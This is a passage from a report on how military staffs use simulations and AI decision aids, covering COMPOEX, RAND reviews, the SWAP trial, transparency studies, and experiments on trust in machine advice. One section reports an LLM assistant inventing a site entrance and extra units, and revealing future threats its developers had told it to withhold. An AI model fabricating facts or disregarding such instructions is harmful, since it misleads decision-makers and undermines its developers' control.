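| 1 | −2 points | +4 points |
| 2.5 | +4 points | +4 points |
| 3 (the default) | +6 points | +4 points |
| 4 | +10 points | +4 points |

Staff who run the model only once will tell the commander that the road gains 6 points and is the better plan. If they vary *g*, they will find that the road is better only if 10 kilometres of it gain more than 2.5 points. This threshold is more useful to the commander because it can be checked, perhaps by interviewing people who live along last year's road, or by building the first 10 kilometres and measuring the effect.

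Changing a number does not test the theory behind it. Suppose that local people care mainly about who gets the building contracts, and the governor gives them all to relatives. Each 10 kilometres of road might then lower the governor's support by one point, for a total loss of 10 points. The staff would not discover this by trying every value of *g* from 1 to 4. Someone has to suggest the rival theory and put it into the model. The COMPOEX participants rated the software highly for trying out actions but doubted that their plan allowed for rival theories. Much of their exploration may therefore have assumed a single account of the war.

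Trying many actions in one model can even make a staff overconfident. If a staff tries 100 actions that would have no effect in reality, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-looking action will appear to gain about 5 points on average. The more actions the staff tries, the more likely it is that the model overestimates the one that looks best. Having 592 actions to choose from therefore helps only if the staff checks the most promising ones by some other means.

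RAND's *Analysis, Analysis Practices, and Implications for Modeling and Simulation*, by Paul Davis and Amy Henninger, recommends using models to find strategies that are flexible, adaptive and robust. A robust strategy works tolerably well under many assumptions. In the example, police pay is the robust choice because it gains 4 points whatever people think of roads. Davis and Henninger also advise combining detailed simulations with simple models and human war games. A human player can bring up things no modeller has thought of, such as the governor's relatives.

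A commander can easily mistake an exploratory run for a prediction. A graph of rising support looks the same whether the planner meant it as a forecast or as one possibility among several, and the planner may have tried six sets of assumptions but have time to brief only one. Under COMPOEX's procedure, planners were supposed to "test and validate" a plan by running it in the models, which encouraged the mistake. A run can show that a plan succeeds if the theory of the conflict is right, but testing that theory requires evidence from outside the model.

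Using a model to choose a plan also blurs the line between exploration and prediction. A poor model can still help the staff raise a question, because they will look for the answer elsewhere. But a commander who picks a plan because it scored higher is relying on a prediction, at least about which plan is better, even if everyone calls the exercise exploratory. The model then needs to be validated for comparing those plans.

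After two weeks of training and use, participants in the trial gave the models' predictive value a neutral rating on average, and the researchers inferred that participants were using them to make some predictions. The researchers had also expected people who trusted the models more to find them more useful for exploring, but the link they found was weak and not statistically significant. With 25 participants, they could easily have missed a real link, but it is also possible that people can learn from a model without believing it.

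### What commanders made of models in the two wars

RAND's *Modeling, Simulation, and Operations Analysis in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2014), by Ben Connable and colleagues, examines how officers treat models when lives depend on the result, which a planning trial cannot show. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had asked RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, how analysts had used models in the two wars and whether the models had helped. The team reviewed the literature and interviewed commanders and analysts. It covered analysis done in the war zones and "reachback", in which analysts in the United States answered questions from the field.

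RAND divided the decisions that models supported into four types.

| Type of decision | Typical questions | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Force protection | Which armour and tactics will reduce casualties? | Often successful; the clearest praise was for work against roadside bombs |
| Logistics | How should supplies move, and where should surgical teams go? | Often successful; saved money and reduced danger to troops |
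| Campaign assessment | Are we winning, and should the strategy change? | Little evidence of success |
| Force structuring | How many troops does the mission need, and of what kinds? | Little evidence of success; no generally accepted method |

Some commanders were enthusiastic, and most said they had benefited particularly from help against improvised explosive devices, the home-made bombs that insurgents planted along roads. The review credits modelling and other analysis with saving "countless lives" and millions of dollars' worth of equipment. These judgements come largely from interviews and a thin literature, without a comparison of units with and without such help, so they are better evidence of which models commanders valued than of how many lives the models saved.

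The logistics work ranged from simple calculations for a single unit to models of supply across a theatre of war. It had the advantage of well-defined questions. An analyst can count trucks and measure flying times, and a commander soon finds out whether the supplies have arrived.

Commanders and analysts were much less satisfied with campaign assessment. Commanders wanted to know whether they were winning and whether a given decision would bring them closer to their objective, but RAND judged that quantitative models could not show this in a counterinsurgency. Its interviewees complained of badly defined problems, inadequate data and a lack of shared, validated methods. *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), Connable's earlier study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, had reached a similar view. It criticised headquarters for relying on aggregated figures that were often inaccurate and misleading, and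 recommended "contextual assessment", a method designed to account for the particular conditions of a counterinsurgency.

Force structuring raised a different problem, because commanders had to justify their troop requests to policymakers. Policymakers, commanders and analysts did not accept any of the available methods as generally sound. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past wars quantitatively, quotes a similar finding by Zanella that the US Army's estimates had failed to persuade civilian leaders because no consistent, valid method supported them. The existing methods were useful in situations that resembled the conditions built into each model, but Zanella judged that current operations no longer resembled those conditions.

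RAND found that, in the harder areas, simulation helped analysts think through problems such as force structure and helped commanders and staffs prepare for deployment. RAND ruled it out only as a live aid to strategic decisions, because the wars were too complex and the data too poor. This largely matches the COMPOEX participants' ratings, in which exploration scored well above prediction and strategic planning was a weak point.

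### Why commanders set models aside

Experience in Iraq and Afghanistan suggests that commanders can accept a model they do not understand if they can see how well it performs. Few commanders could have checked the mathematics behind a theatre-level supply model, but many welcomed the results because they could see whether convoys got through. They could also see whether new armour stopped a blast. Commanders may refuse to use a model when they cannot see how it works, but if opacity had been the main obstacle in these wars, it should have affected every type of model. The comparison with models for campaign assessment is rough, since work against roadside bombs was also more urgent.

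Inspecting the model would not have revealed the problems caused by poor data. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan collected information to run operations, and analysts later had to reuse it for other purposes. The resulting records were incomplete, inaccurate and inconsistent, and analysts could not clearly tell how much was missing from a combined dataset. If patrols stop visiting a dangerous district, for example, they will report fewer attacks there, and the district will look calmer on the commander's chart. A commander who followed every step from the reports to the chart could still wrongly conclude that attacks had fallen, unless warned that nobody had patrolled the district for a month. RAND found that analysts could sometimes manage such gaps in local, tactical problems but rarely in strategic ones.

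Weak theory would remain a problem even if the data were perfect. An analyst might know exactly how many schools had opened and how many insurgents had died, but not how either figure related to winning the war. A full explanation of a campaign model would show the commander that someone had guessed at this relationship, which would be useful to know but a reason to trust the model less. RAND warned that buying more similar models for campaign assessment and force structuring, without rethinking the theory, would be "putting good money after bad".

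Opacity, poor data and weak theory call for different remedies. A tool for tracing results, like the one COMPOEX had, helps with opacity. When the data are poor, someone needs to tell the commander what is missing and how the gaps might change the result. When the theory is weak, the staff can show the commander what rival theories would imply, or leave the model out of the decision.

Some of what looks like disuse may also have been good judgement. Ignoring a model is disuse only if the model would have helped, and the review found little evidence that campaign models would have. If commanders were right to ignore these models, training them to trust the models more would have done harm.

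Disuse in the strict sense is more likely where sound analysis was available but did not inform the decision. RAND found that some commanders only partly understood what analysts could and could not do, and what they needed for their work. This hindered much useful work, although it also left enterprising analysts free to find their own problems to study. Many analysts had little time to do so. Once a commander liked a report, headquarters often kept demanding new editions, whether or not they were useful.

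Speed was another obstacle. Commanders and analysts praised reachback, but analysts in the United States generally could not support a decision that had to be made within 72 hours, and they knew less about local conditions. COMPOEX was quick once it was running, but ten people, some of them part-time, had needed three and a half months to build its models, so a staff facing a new crisis in an unfamiliar country would have had to plan without it.

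RAND advised commanders to tell analysts which decisions they faced, insist on objectivity, and heed the assumptions and caveats attached to any recommendation. It asked modellers to say explicitly where their methods stopped being useful. It also suggested adding social scientists, intelligence analysts and civilian advisers to the teams, who would be better placed to question a model's theory of society. Commanders don't need to learn modelling to follow this advice, but they do need analysts who are willing to tell a senior officer that a question has no reliable numerical answer.

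### After COMPOEX

It is unclear whether any headquarters used COMPOEX in a real campaign. Hansberger and colleagues wrote of its transition to "field settings" but described no use there. The trial followed effects-based operations, a planning approach that Joint Forces Command, the project's institutional home, abandoned in 2008. The command closed in 2011. Either event could have ended COMPOEX, regardless of what its users thought of the models.

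Other social simulations were used in the war. *Policy Simulation in a Warzone* describes work with the US special operations command in Afghanistan from August 2011 to February 2012, using system dynamics, a method that models how causes and effects feed back on each other. The paper first covers support for the campaign, then the start of a longer study of why the intervention had produced counterintuitive outcomes. Explaining past events in this way is an exploratory use of simulation and requires less of a model than forecasting does.

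Upkeep was a wider problem for models of this type. *DoD sociocultural behavior analysis modeling technologies* (2013), a briefing for US Pacific Command, listed missing data, models of limited scope, little reuse of software and no plan for maintaining products over their lifetime. The briefing partly argued for more investment, so it may overemphasize the failings. But a model of a society does go out of date as leaders die and alliances change.

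DARPA's *Causal Exploration*, the description of a later programme, says that existing tools depend on databases that cannot be updated automatically. It also says the tools are generally unsuitable for planners to use directly, because expert modellers have to assemble, configure and run them and interpret the output. The description does not name COMPOEX, and an agency starting a new programme has an interest in finding fault with older tools. Still, the criticism casts doubt on the hope, raised by the 25-person trial, that planners would soon manage without specialists. The new programme aimed to let users quickly build and maintain a causal model of their own conflict. DARPA presented it as a way to understand a conflict and did not promise that it would forecast the outcome.

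## Planning interfaces for staff officers

Modellers spent months preparing COMPOEX before a planner could use it. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment wanted a tool that a staff officer could run in a web browser without a technician. Its prototype, SWAP (Simulation-supported Wargaming for Analysis of Plans), covers land operations by a battalion or brigade, so it models movement, terrain and combat but not politics.

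In *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations*, Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2020) describe how cadets at the Norwegian Military Academy choose a course of action without a simulation, then spend 10 to 12 hours playing it out in Steel Beasts, a simulator that runs in real time and needs people to operate its units. The simulation can help refine the chosen plan but comes too late to help choose it. The SWAP team wanted simulation to be fast enough for a staff to test several plans before the commander picks one.

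### A session with SWAP

The planner starts with a digital map of the battalion's units and clicks on a unit to give it a task. Black arrows stand for movement, red for an attack to seize an area, green for supporting fire and yellow for engineers clearing a way through an obstacle. The planner can also draw phase lines across the routes to mark where units wait for each other. SWAP translates the drawing into a standard computer language for military orders, so nobody has to enter the plan again for the simulation.

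When the planner orders a movement, SWAP proposes a route by weighing five factors. The weights depend on which of two kinds of movement the planner has chosen.

| Factor | Weight for a fast move | Weight for a cautious move |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 3 | 1 |
| Ground that is easy to drive on | 2 | 3 |
| Concealment by vegetation | 0 | 3 |
| Cover from hills and slopes | 0 | 2 |
| Distance from the enemy | 0 | 0 |

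SWAP gives distance from the enemy no weight in either case, although it does consider enemy positions when it looks for concealment and cover. A planner might assume from the name that a cautious route keeps well away from the enemy, and would see nothing in the arrow on the map to correct this. Planners could drag a route through other points but could not change the weights.

SWAP also estimates travel time, assuming 40 km/h on roads and less across country. The estimate is for a single tank, so the planner has to add time for a larger unit. For example, if 60 vehicles drive 100 metres apart at 40 km/h, the last arrives about nine minutes after the first.

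A second terrain tool colours the positions from which troops could see much of a chosen area while staying close to cover. It uses only the height of the ground, so a wood could block the view from a position SWAP recommends. The planner has to check for this.

The planner then starts the simulation and watches the units move while SWAP updates their health, fuel and ammunition, then shows a summary at the end. The planner looks for units that arrive too late to support each other, run short of supplies or take heavy losses, changes the plan and runs it again. SWAP does not identify the best plan. Seehuus and colleagues call it a mainly passive system, one that supplies data and displays while the user designs the solution. They contrast it with more active prototypes, including a Swedish-led one that simulates many variations of a plan and suggests the best.

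### Fifty-two cadets

In February 2019, 52 final-year cadets tried SWAP in 17 groups, each acting as a small battalion planning staff. Each group spent two hours planning one operation with SWAP and two hours planning another on a large paper map with plastic overlays and wooden pieces. About half the groups used SWAP first. The cadets had seen a presentation two days earlier and had 30 minutes to practise. They planned against a single enemy course of action, which the simulated enemy then followed exactly.

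The cadets learned to use all of SWAP's functions fairly easily. They pasted its maps into their briefings and cited simulated losses and supply problems when comparing plans. They liked the terrain tools and thought these would help most on unfamiliar ground, where a planner has only the map to go by.

They also complained that a plan with many tasks cluttered the screen, and they wanted to see more clearly who was doing what, where and when. They wanted standard military symbols, artillery and air support, which SWAP lacked. Some wanted to bypass the route planner and draw their own routes, while others would have valued it more if they could set its priorities. These requests suggest that they would accept SWAP's routes more readily if they could control how it chose them, but the researchers published no measurements of trust.

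The cadets liked that SWAP calculates combat statistically for whole units, because they had seen vehicles behave badly in simulators that model each one separately. Seehuus and colleagues give the example of a unit that takes position in full view of the enemy instead of behind a hilltop. The cadets' reason deserves some caution, because avoiding such visible blunders does not make a statistical model's loss figures more accurate. An officer who sees a tank parked on a skyline knows that the model is wrong, but has no such visible sign when a statistical model gets the losses wrong by the same amount.

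Speed was the biggest practical problem. SWAP ran at about seven times real time, which was too slow for the cadets to simulate several plans and still finish their briefings. At that rate, a six-hour operation takes about 51 minutes to simulate, and testing three plans against three enemy plans would take nearly eight hours. SWAP would have to run at 108 times real time to finish all nine runs in half an hour. A staff with time for only one run cannot find out how much the result depends on what the enemy does.

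The trial could not establish whether SWAP led to better plans. The researchers told the cadets that trying out SWAP mattered more than producing a good briefing, and they acknowledge that this made the comparison with paper maps somewhat unfair. They postponed analyzing their hypotheses about decision making. The cadets were also novice planners, and the researchers note that experienced officers might see things differently.

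### From the manual to the briefing

SWAP's display relied on rough combat and supply models from a commercial simulation package. The team acknowledged that it had not validated these models thoroughly and said they must be validated before anyone uses them for real decisions.

The cadets received a short manual in Norwegian with the known faults in red. It explained that in the simulation, engineers cleared any obstacle by waiting beside it for one hour. Other units could drive through a minefield, and the manual asked cadets not to do this. Artillery had no effect. The enemy would do nothing unexpected, and a unit that got through in the simulation might not get through in reality. The manual also warned that an attacking unit might take a different route from the one on the screen, because the display and the simulation measured the route to different points.

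Few developers give users such a frank list, but its warnings did not necessarily reach the person making the decision. One group wrote on its briefing slide, "Based on simulation this COA will lead to the highest losses of engineers." The group recommended that the engineers follow one of the squadrons until they reached the minefields. That may be good tactics, but the losses came from a model in which engineers stand still for an hour at every obstacle and friendly artillery cannot suppress the enemy shooting at them. Either simplification could have inflated the figure. The group noted on the slide that it had simulated only part of the plan, but did not mention the hour's wait or the lack of artillery suppression.

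The cadets who wrote the slide had the manual, and they may have explained the model's limits aloud. A commander who saw only the slide would have had no reason to doubt the number. SWAP could attach the relevant limits to each result, so that a screenshot of engineer losses includes a note about how the model treats breaching.

Most of the cadets' feedback supported the same conclusion. In an earlier paper on the trial, *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning*, Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2019) concluded that a system must state the limits of its models explicitly, because otherwise users cannot tell where the software's advice should end and human judgement begin. In their later report, they added that officers will probably need to study models and their limitations.

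### What, why and what next

The SWAP team drew on situation awareness, which psychologists commonly divide into noticing what is there, understanding how it fits together and anticipating what will happen. The map and the drawn plan were meant to help with the first two, and the simulation with the third. In 2014 Jessie Chen, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues had already used the same three steps in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sets out what an "agent" (software that makes or carries out plans) should show its user about itself.

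Suppose, for example, that a battalion must cross a river before dawn and a planning tool has proposed a site.

| Level | What the display shows | River-crossing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current actions and plans | Build a floating bridge at the southern site from 22:00 and start crossing at 01:00 |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Woods hide the approach, the banks are firm and the known enemy positions are far away |
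| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain this is | The battalion is across by 05:00, or as late as 06:30 if the current is strong |

A tool that shows only Level 1 gives the commander an instruction to accept or refuse. Level 2 gives reasons that an officer can check against what the staff knows about the banks and the enemy. Only Level 3 shows that the plan might miss its deadline.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the main experiment. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with Level 1 alone, eight with Levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's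 intent or new intelligence, so a participant who always chose it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

Participants performed better as the display showed more levels. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, without reporting a higher workload or taking longer to respond. *Human/AI collaborations improve via Army Research Laboratory program*, a trade-press account by Iriarte (2018), reports that greater transparency in the Army's studies helped users accept correct plans and reject wrong ones.

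*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two studies of such displays, reports that more transparency raised trust only up to a point, and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Showing uncertainty could still help, because trust can become better calibrated without rising on average.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that performance improved consistently across experiments with two systems, one for controlling several uncrewed vehicles and one for a robot that accompanies an infantry squad. These results come from the group that devised the scheme, and wider evidence was limited for some time. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence ministry's research organisation, found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency. Daronnat (2022) later used the three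 levels in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* and found that explanations describing the situation helped participants more than explanations prescribing what to do.

A planning staff faces a harder problem than the participants in the vehicle experiments. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (Chan, 2017) describes the operator's job as evaluating an agent's recommendations, diagnosing problems and knowing when to reject a wrong decision. Mercado's team could measure how well participants did this because the team had decided which plan was right in each mission. The participants also had the outside information that made the agent wrong, so once they could see its reasons, they could notice what was missing from them.

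Staff officers may not have the missing information, or may not realise that it is missing. If SWAP had a Level 3 display, it could show forecast engineer losses with a range of uncertainty without revealing that artillery has no effect in its model, because the range would cover only variation inside that model. A planning display therefore also needs to list the factors that matter to the plan but that the tool leaves out, which the three levels do not guarantee.

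### A language-model assistant in a busy control room

A language-model assistant can supply all three levels in conversation. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested such an assistant for CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a simulated industrial site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They had to investigate each threat and send the right units to resolve it.

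The assistant consisted of three language models from OpenAI. One took about two minutes to write an overall plan at the start. A second suggested a next step within about ten seconds whenever the situation changed, and a third answered typed questions. Participants saw the next step but not the overall plan behind it, and the assistant gave its reasons only if they asked, which they seldom did. In a typical session they gave about four simple replies, such as "yes" to an offer of more detail, and asked roughly one question of their own.

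Everyone did the task four times, with few or many threats and with or without the assistant. The easier version had five threats, one after another over ten minutes. The harder one had 14, several of which could be active at once.

| Average result | Few threats, no assistant | Few threats, assistant | Many threats, no assistant | Many threats, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
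| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 75 | 72 | 67 | 61.5 |
| Trust in the assistant (0–100) | – | 70 | – | 52.5 |

When there were many threats, participants who had the assistant investigated about two fewer of the 14, a statistically significant difference. The assistant did not significantly change how many threats they resolved, how fast they responded, or how they rated overall workload and usability. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable with and without it, which understates the drop in investigations. The usability scores were higher than COMPOEX's 54 to 60, but the tasks were very different.

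Eye-tracking data suggest that participants missed threats because the assistant drew their attention away from the map of the site. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and the time they spent watching the map fell by 26% when there were few threats and 19% when there were many. The assistant's advice appeared as dense text in a separate window, so people had to read whole sentences while the situation changed. Unlike the senior officers on the *Vincennes*, participants did read the extra display.

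Most of the assistant's suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but they did not formally measure its accuracy. It also made things up. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map showed water, and told someone who asked that more armed units were available, although its instructions listed only one. It also revealed threats that had not yet happened. The developers had instructed it not to do this, but the schedule of threats was in the files it used to write its plan. Keeping the schedule out of those files would have been a stronger safeguard than the instruction.

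Trust in the assistant fell sharply when participants were busy. As with COMPOEX, nobody can judge whether the drop was justified without accuracy figures. It may have been, because the assistant had no data on where the units were, and this mattered most when several threats required the same few units.

The test was small, and the participants were new to the task and the tool. It used o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o, models well behind those available in late 2026, so it is a poor guide to how often a current assistant would invent an entrance. A better model alone would not solve the problem of attention, but one that wrote less and marked its advice on the map might. The simple task also gave the assistant little chance to help. A plans cell comparing three courses of action over an afternoon would have more to ask and more time to read the answers.

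### Agreement and explanation

Reading an explanation would be worth the time if it helped people judge when a tool deserves trust. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how explanations affect trust. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and the company SoarTech ran the study for a DARPA programme on delegating difficult decisions to machines. They recruited 263 civilians online, none with medical training. Participants read about casualties and chose whom to treat. They then saw an artificial decision-maker make either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case, and rated how much they trusted it.

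One group could press a button to see an explanation, a second saw it automatically and a third got none. Agreement had the clearest effect on trust, with the odds of a higher rating 1.87 times as great when the machine had made the same choice as the participant. The odds in the group without an explanation were 0.64 times those in the group with the button, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically rather than on request made almost no difference.

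Smith and colleagues also report that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the machine, but their data support neither this conclusion nor its opposite. In their regression, the estimated effect was larger among people who disagreed. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 for them and by about 0.90 (0.64 × 1.41) for those who agreed. The difference between the two groups was well within what chance could produce.

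Advice is most useful when it differs from what the commander already thinks. A commander who follows a planning tool only when it agrees will make the same decisions as without it, but with more confidence. If designers try to raise trust by making the tool imitate the commander's choices, as the DARPA programme proposed for decisions on which experts disagree, the tool can no longer reveal the commander's mistakes.

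The experiment could not measure calibrated trust because it scored whether the machine's choices matched the participant's, not whether they were correct. Smith and colleagues discuss decisions under heavy cognitive load but did not vary the load. They call the work a pilot study and recommend field experiments under time pressure.

### One recommendation, or evidence on every option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thinks designers have been explaining the wrong thing. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster, like most decision-support software, always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the reasons for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only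 three chose Bluster.

Miller argues that experts usually think of a few likely options by intuition, then look for evidence for and against each, and that a recommendation interrupts this process by fixing their attention on one answer. The usual explanation then gives reasons for that answer and against the others, which doesn't help a user who disagrees work out whether another option would be better. In experiments Miller cites, explanations did little to stop people from following bad advice, often because people paid little attention to them. Sometimes the explanations made the problem worse.

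Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses which options to examine and the software supplies evidence for and against each. The software may rule out unlikely options but need not recommend one. Miller draws support from Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

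In the river-crossing example, the tool recommends the southern site. If it explains itself in the usual way, it adds that the northern ford is too deep and the central bridge too exposed. The commander had favoured the ford because it is closest to the objective, and now has to choose between giving way and overruling the machine. An evaluative display might show this instead:

| Site | Evidence for | Evidence against |
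|---|---|---|
| Northern ford | Shortest way to the objective; the river upstream has dropped 40 cm in four days | The water was 1.5 m deep four days ago, and the vehicles can wade through only 1.3 m |
| Central bridge | Still standing; quickest crossing if it holds | Nobody has checked it for damage or explosives; both banks are open ground |
| Southern floating bridge | Hidden approach; firm banks; far from known enemy positions | Three hours to build; the battalion has equipment for only one bridge |

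The ford is listed as "too deep" because of an old measurement. If the water there has fallen as much as it has upstream, the ford is now about 1.1 metres deep and the vehicles can cross. A patrol could check the depth in perhaps 40 minutes. The table also shows a weakness in the recommended plan, which is that the battalion cannot try again if it loses the floating bridge.

The evaluative display takes longer to use. Suppose the commander can read the recommendation and its reasons in two minutes but needs one minute to consider each of the 12 pieces of evidence in the table. Using the display then takes 12 minutes instead of two, plus another 40 if the commander sends the patrol. That is a small delay for a division with two days to plan, but a company commander with an hour would spend a fifth of it reading the table. A commander who started reading at 21:50 could not finish before the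 engineers were due to start building at 22:00.

A recommendation can also take more time than it seems to, because if the commander disagrees with it, the staff has to assess the ford without the tool's help. If this takes 30 minutes and happens with one recommendation in three, the average time is 2 + 30/3 = 12 minutes, the same as for the evaluative display. Recommendations save time mainly when the commander usually accepts them, which is also when the commander is most likely to accept a wrong one.

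Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore. This covers much of a staff's planning but excludes a Patriot crew with one minute to decide. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce cognitive load. In related experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, software made people think before showing them a recommendation. This slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they liked it least of the designs they tried and did not perform significantly better overall.

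Miller argues for evaluative AI and sketches a medical display, but reports no test of evaluative AI itself. The idea suits military planning, where staffs already war-game several courses of action and look for weaknesses in each. SWAP partly follows this approach, because officers bring their own plans and use the simulation to find faults. But SWAP forecasts what will happen, and planners must work out which parts of the forecast count as evidence.

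An evaluative display can also mislead, because five minor advantages take up more room on the screen than one fatal flaw, and whoever writes the software decides what counts as evidence. A language model that invents an entrance could also invent a firm riverbank and list it as an advantage. Each entry therefore needs a source and a time, such as "patrol report, four days ago", so that an officer who knows nothing about the model can judge the evidence as a staff would any other report.

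## Experiments with soldiers and cadets on following machine advice

Three teams have tested how soldiers or officer cadets respond to machine advice. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine. American cadets treated advice from people and machines almost the same. Labels imitating an object detector had no detectable effect on Australian cadets. All three experiments dealt with one target at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing between plans.

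### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler tested whether soldiers defer to targeting software, as many legal and ethical scholars assume. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the basic design, participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts, according to the team's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

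In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was clearest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. He gives the direction of these effects but not their size. He reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

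The soldiers' opinion of the software may not have fallen as the stakes rose. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 85%. If few civilians are at risk, the officer might require 80% confidence to approve a strike, and would accept a target from either source. If many are at risk, the officer might require 88%, and would accept only the analysts' target. Rejecting the software's target is disuse only if the officer underrates the software. The extra caution is justified if the software really is less accurate than the analysts.

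Researchers also learn little about whether soldiers check advice enough by comparing their responses to a machine and a person. If soldiers approved 95% of the targets suggested by the analysts and 90% of those suggested by the software, they would appear averse to the software even though they approved nearly everything it suggested.

The researchers then added "explainable AI" features. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the study's abstract, these were three points of source data in each strike scenario. Such data give the officer evidence about the target but do not show how the software weighed that evidence or how often the software had been wrong before. They resemble the evidence that Miller wants displays to provide, but Miller also wants the evidence against each option, which the officer would not see if all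 three points favoured the strike.

Shereshevsky reports that the added detail eliminated the gap between human and machine advice and, in the abstract, that it led to more thoughtful evaluations. A higher approval rate does not in itself mean better decisions. In a hypothetical example, software recommends 100 strikes, 80 on valid targets and 20 by mistake.

| What officers see | Valid targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Total approved |
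|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| Source data that only make the advice more acceptable | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| Source data that help officers spot mistakes | 66 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 70 |

If officers approve 70% of human analysts' targets, the gap disappears in both of the last two rows, even though officers approve 14 mistaken strikes in one row and four in the other. The gap would also close if the extra detail made officers doubt the human analysts more. The reported results measure willingness to approve strikes, so they show that source data changed acceptance, but not that soldiers became better at telling good targets from bad ones.

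According to the comment, also, only the second experiment included the source data. If so, the comparison is between two separate experiments, and differences in participants or procedure may explain part of the change. The same reader notes from the paper's tables that men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. A high approval rate may therefore depend on who is approving as well as on what the software shows.

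In a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately when AI gave them more explainable recommendations, although self-described experts engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. People who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the software presented them differently each time. The recommendations in that part of the study were for user-interface settings, which are very different from decisions about a strike.

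### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues used a task with known answers so they could count mistakes. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

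Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier and five harder test rounds. They had seven or ten seconds per round, and part of the aircraft was obscured. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer, except in some rounds when they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst and whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested.

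Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave advice, because participants could check the aircraft in those rounds against a visual guide.

| Easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Coded as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
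| Model's estimate of errors when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. When the algorithm was wrong, civilians followed it in an estimated 18.2% of rounds and cadets in 8.3%. The error rates of 9.0% for civilians and 3.9% for cadets are about half as high because they also cover the rounds in which the algorithm was right, which were about half the total.

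The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after advice of any kind. The rates are 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets in the summary tables, but 11.6% and 6.5% in the discussion of results. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The lower figures may cover only the easier rounds, which would mean that civilians changed about a third of their answers in the harder rounds and cadets about a fifth. That would make sense, because people had less information when a feature was completely hidden, but the text seems to describe all ten rounds. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as civilians.

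The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. They say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but they analyzed too many rounds for that. The cadets had 1,180 easier rounds, and an algorithm advised them in 44% of these, or about 519. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of the advised rounds, so it must also count rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

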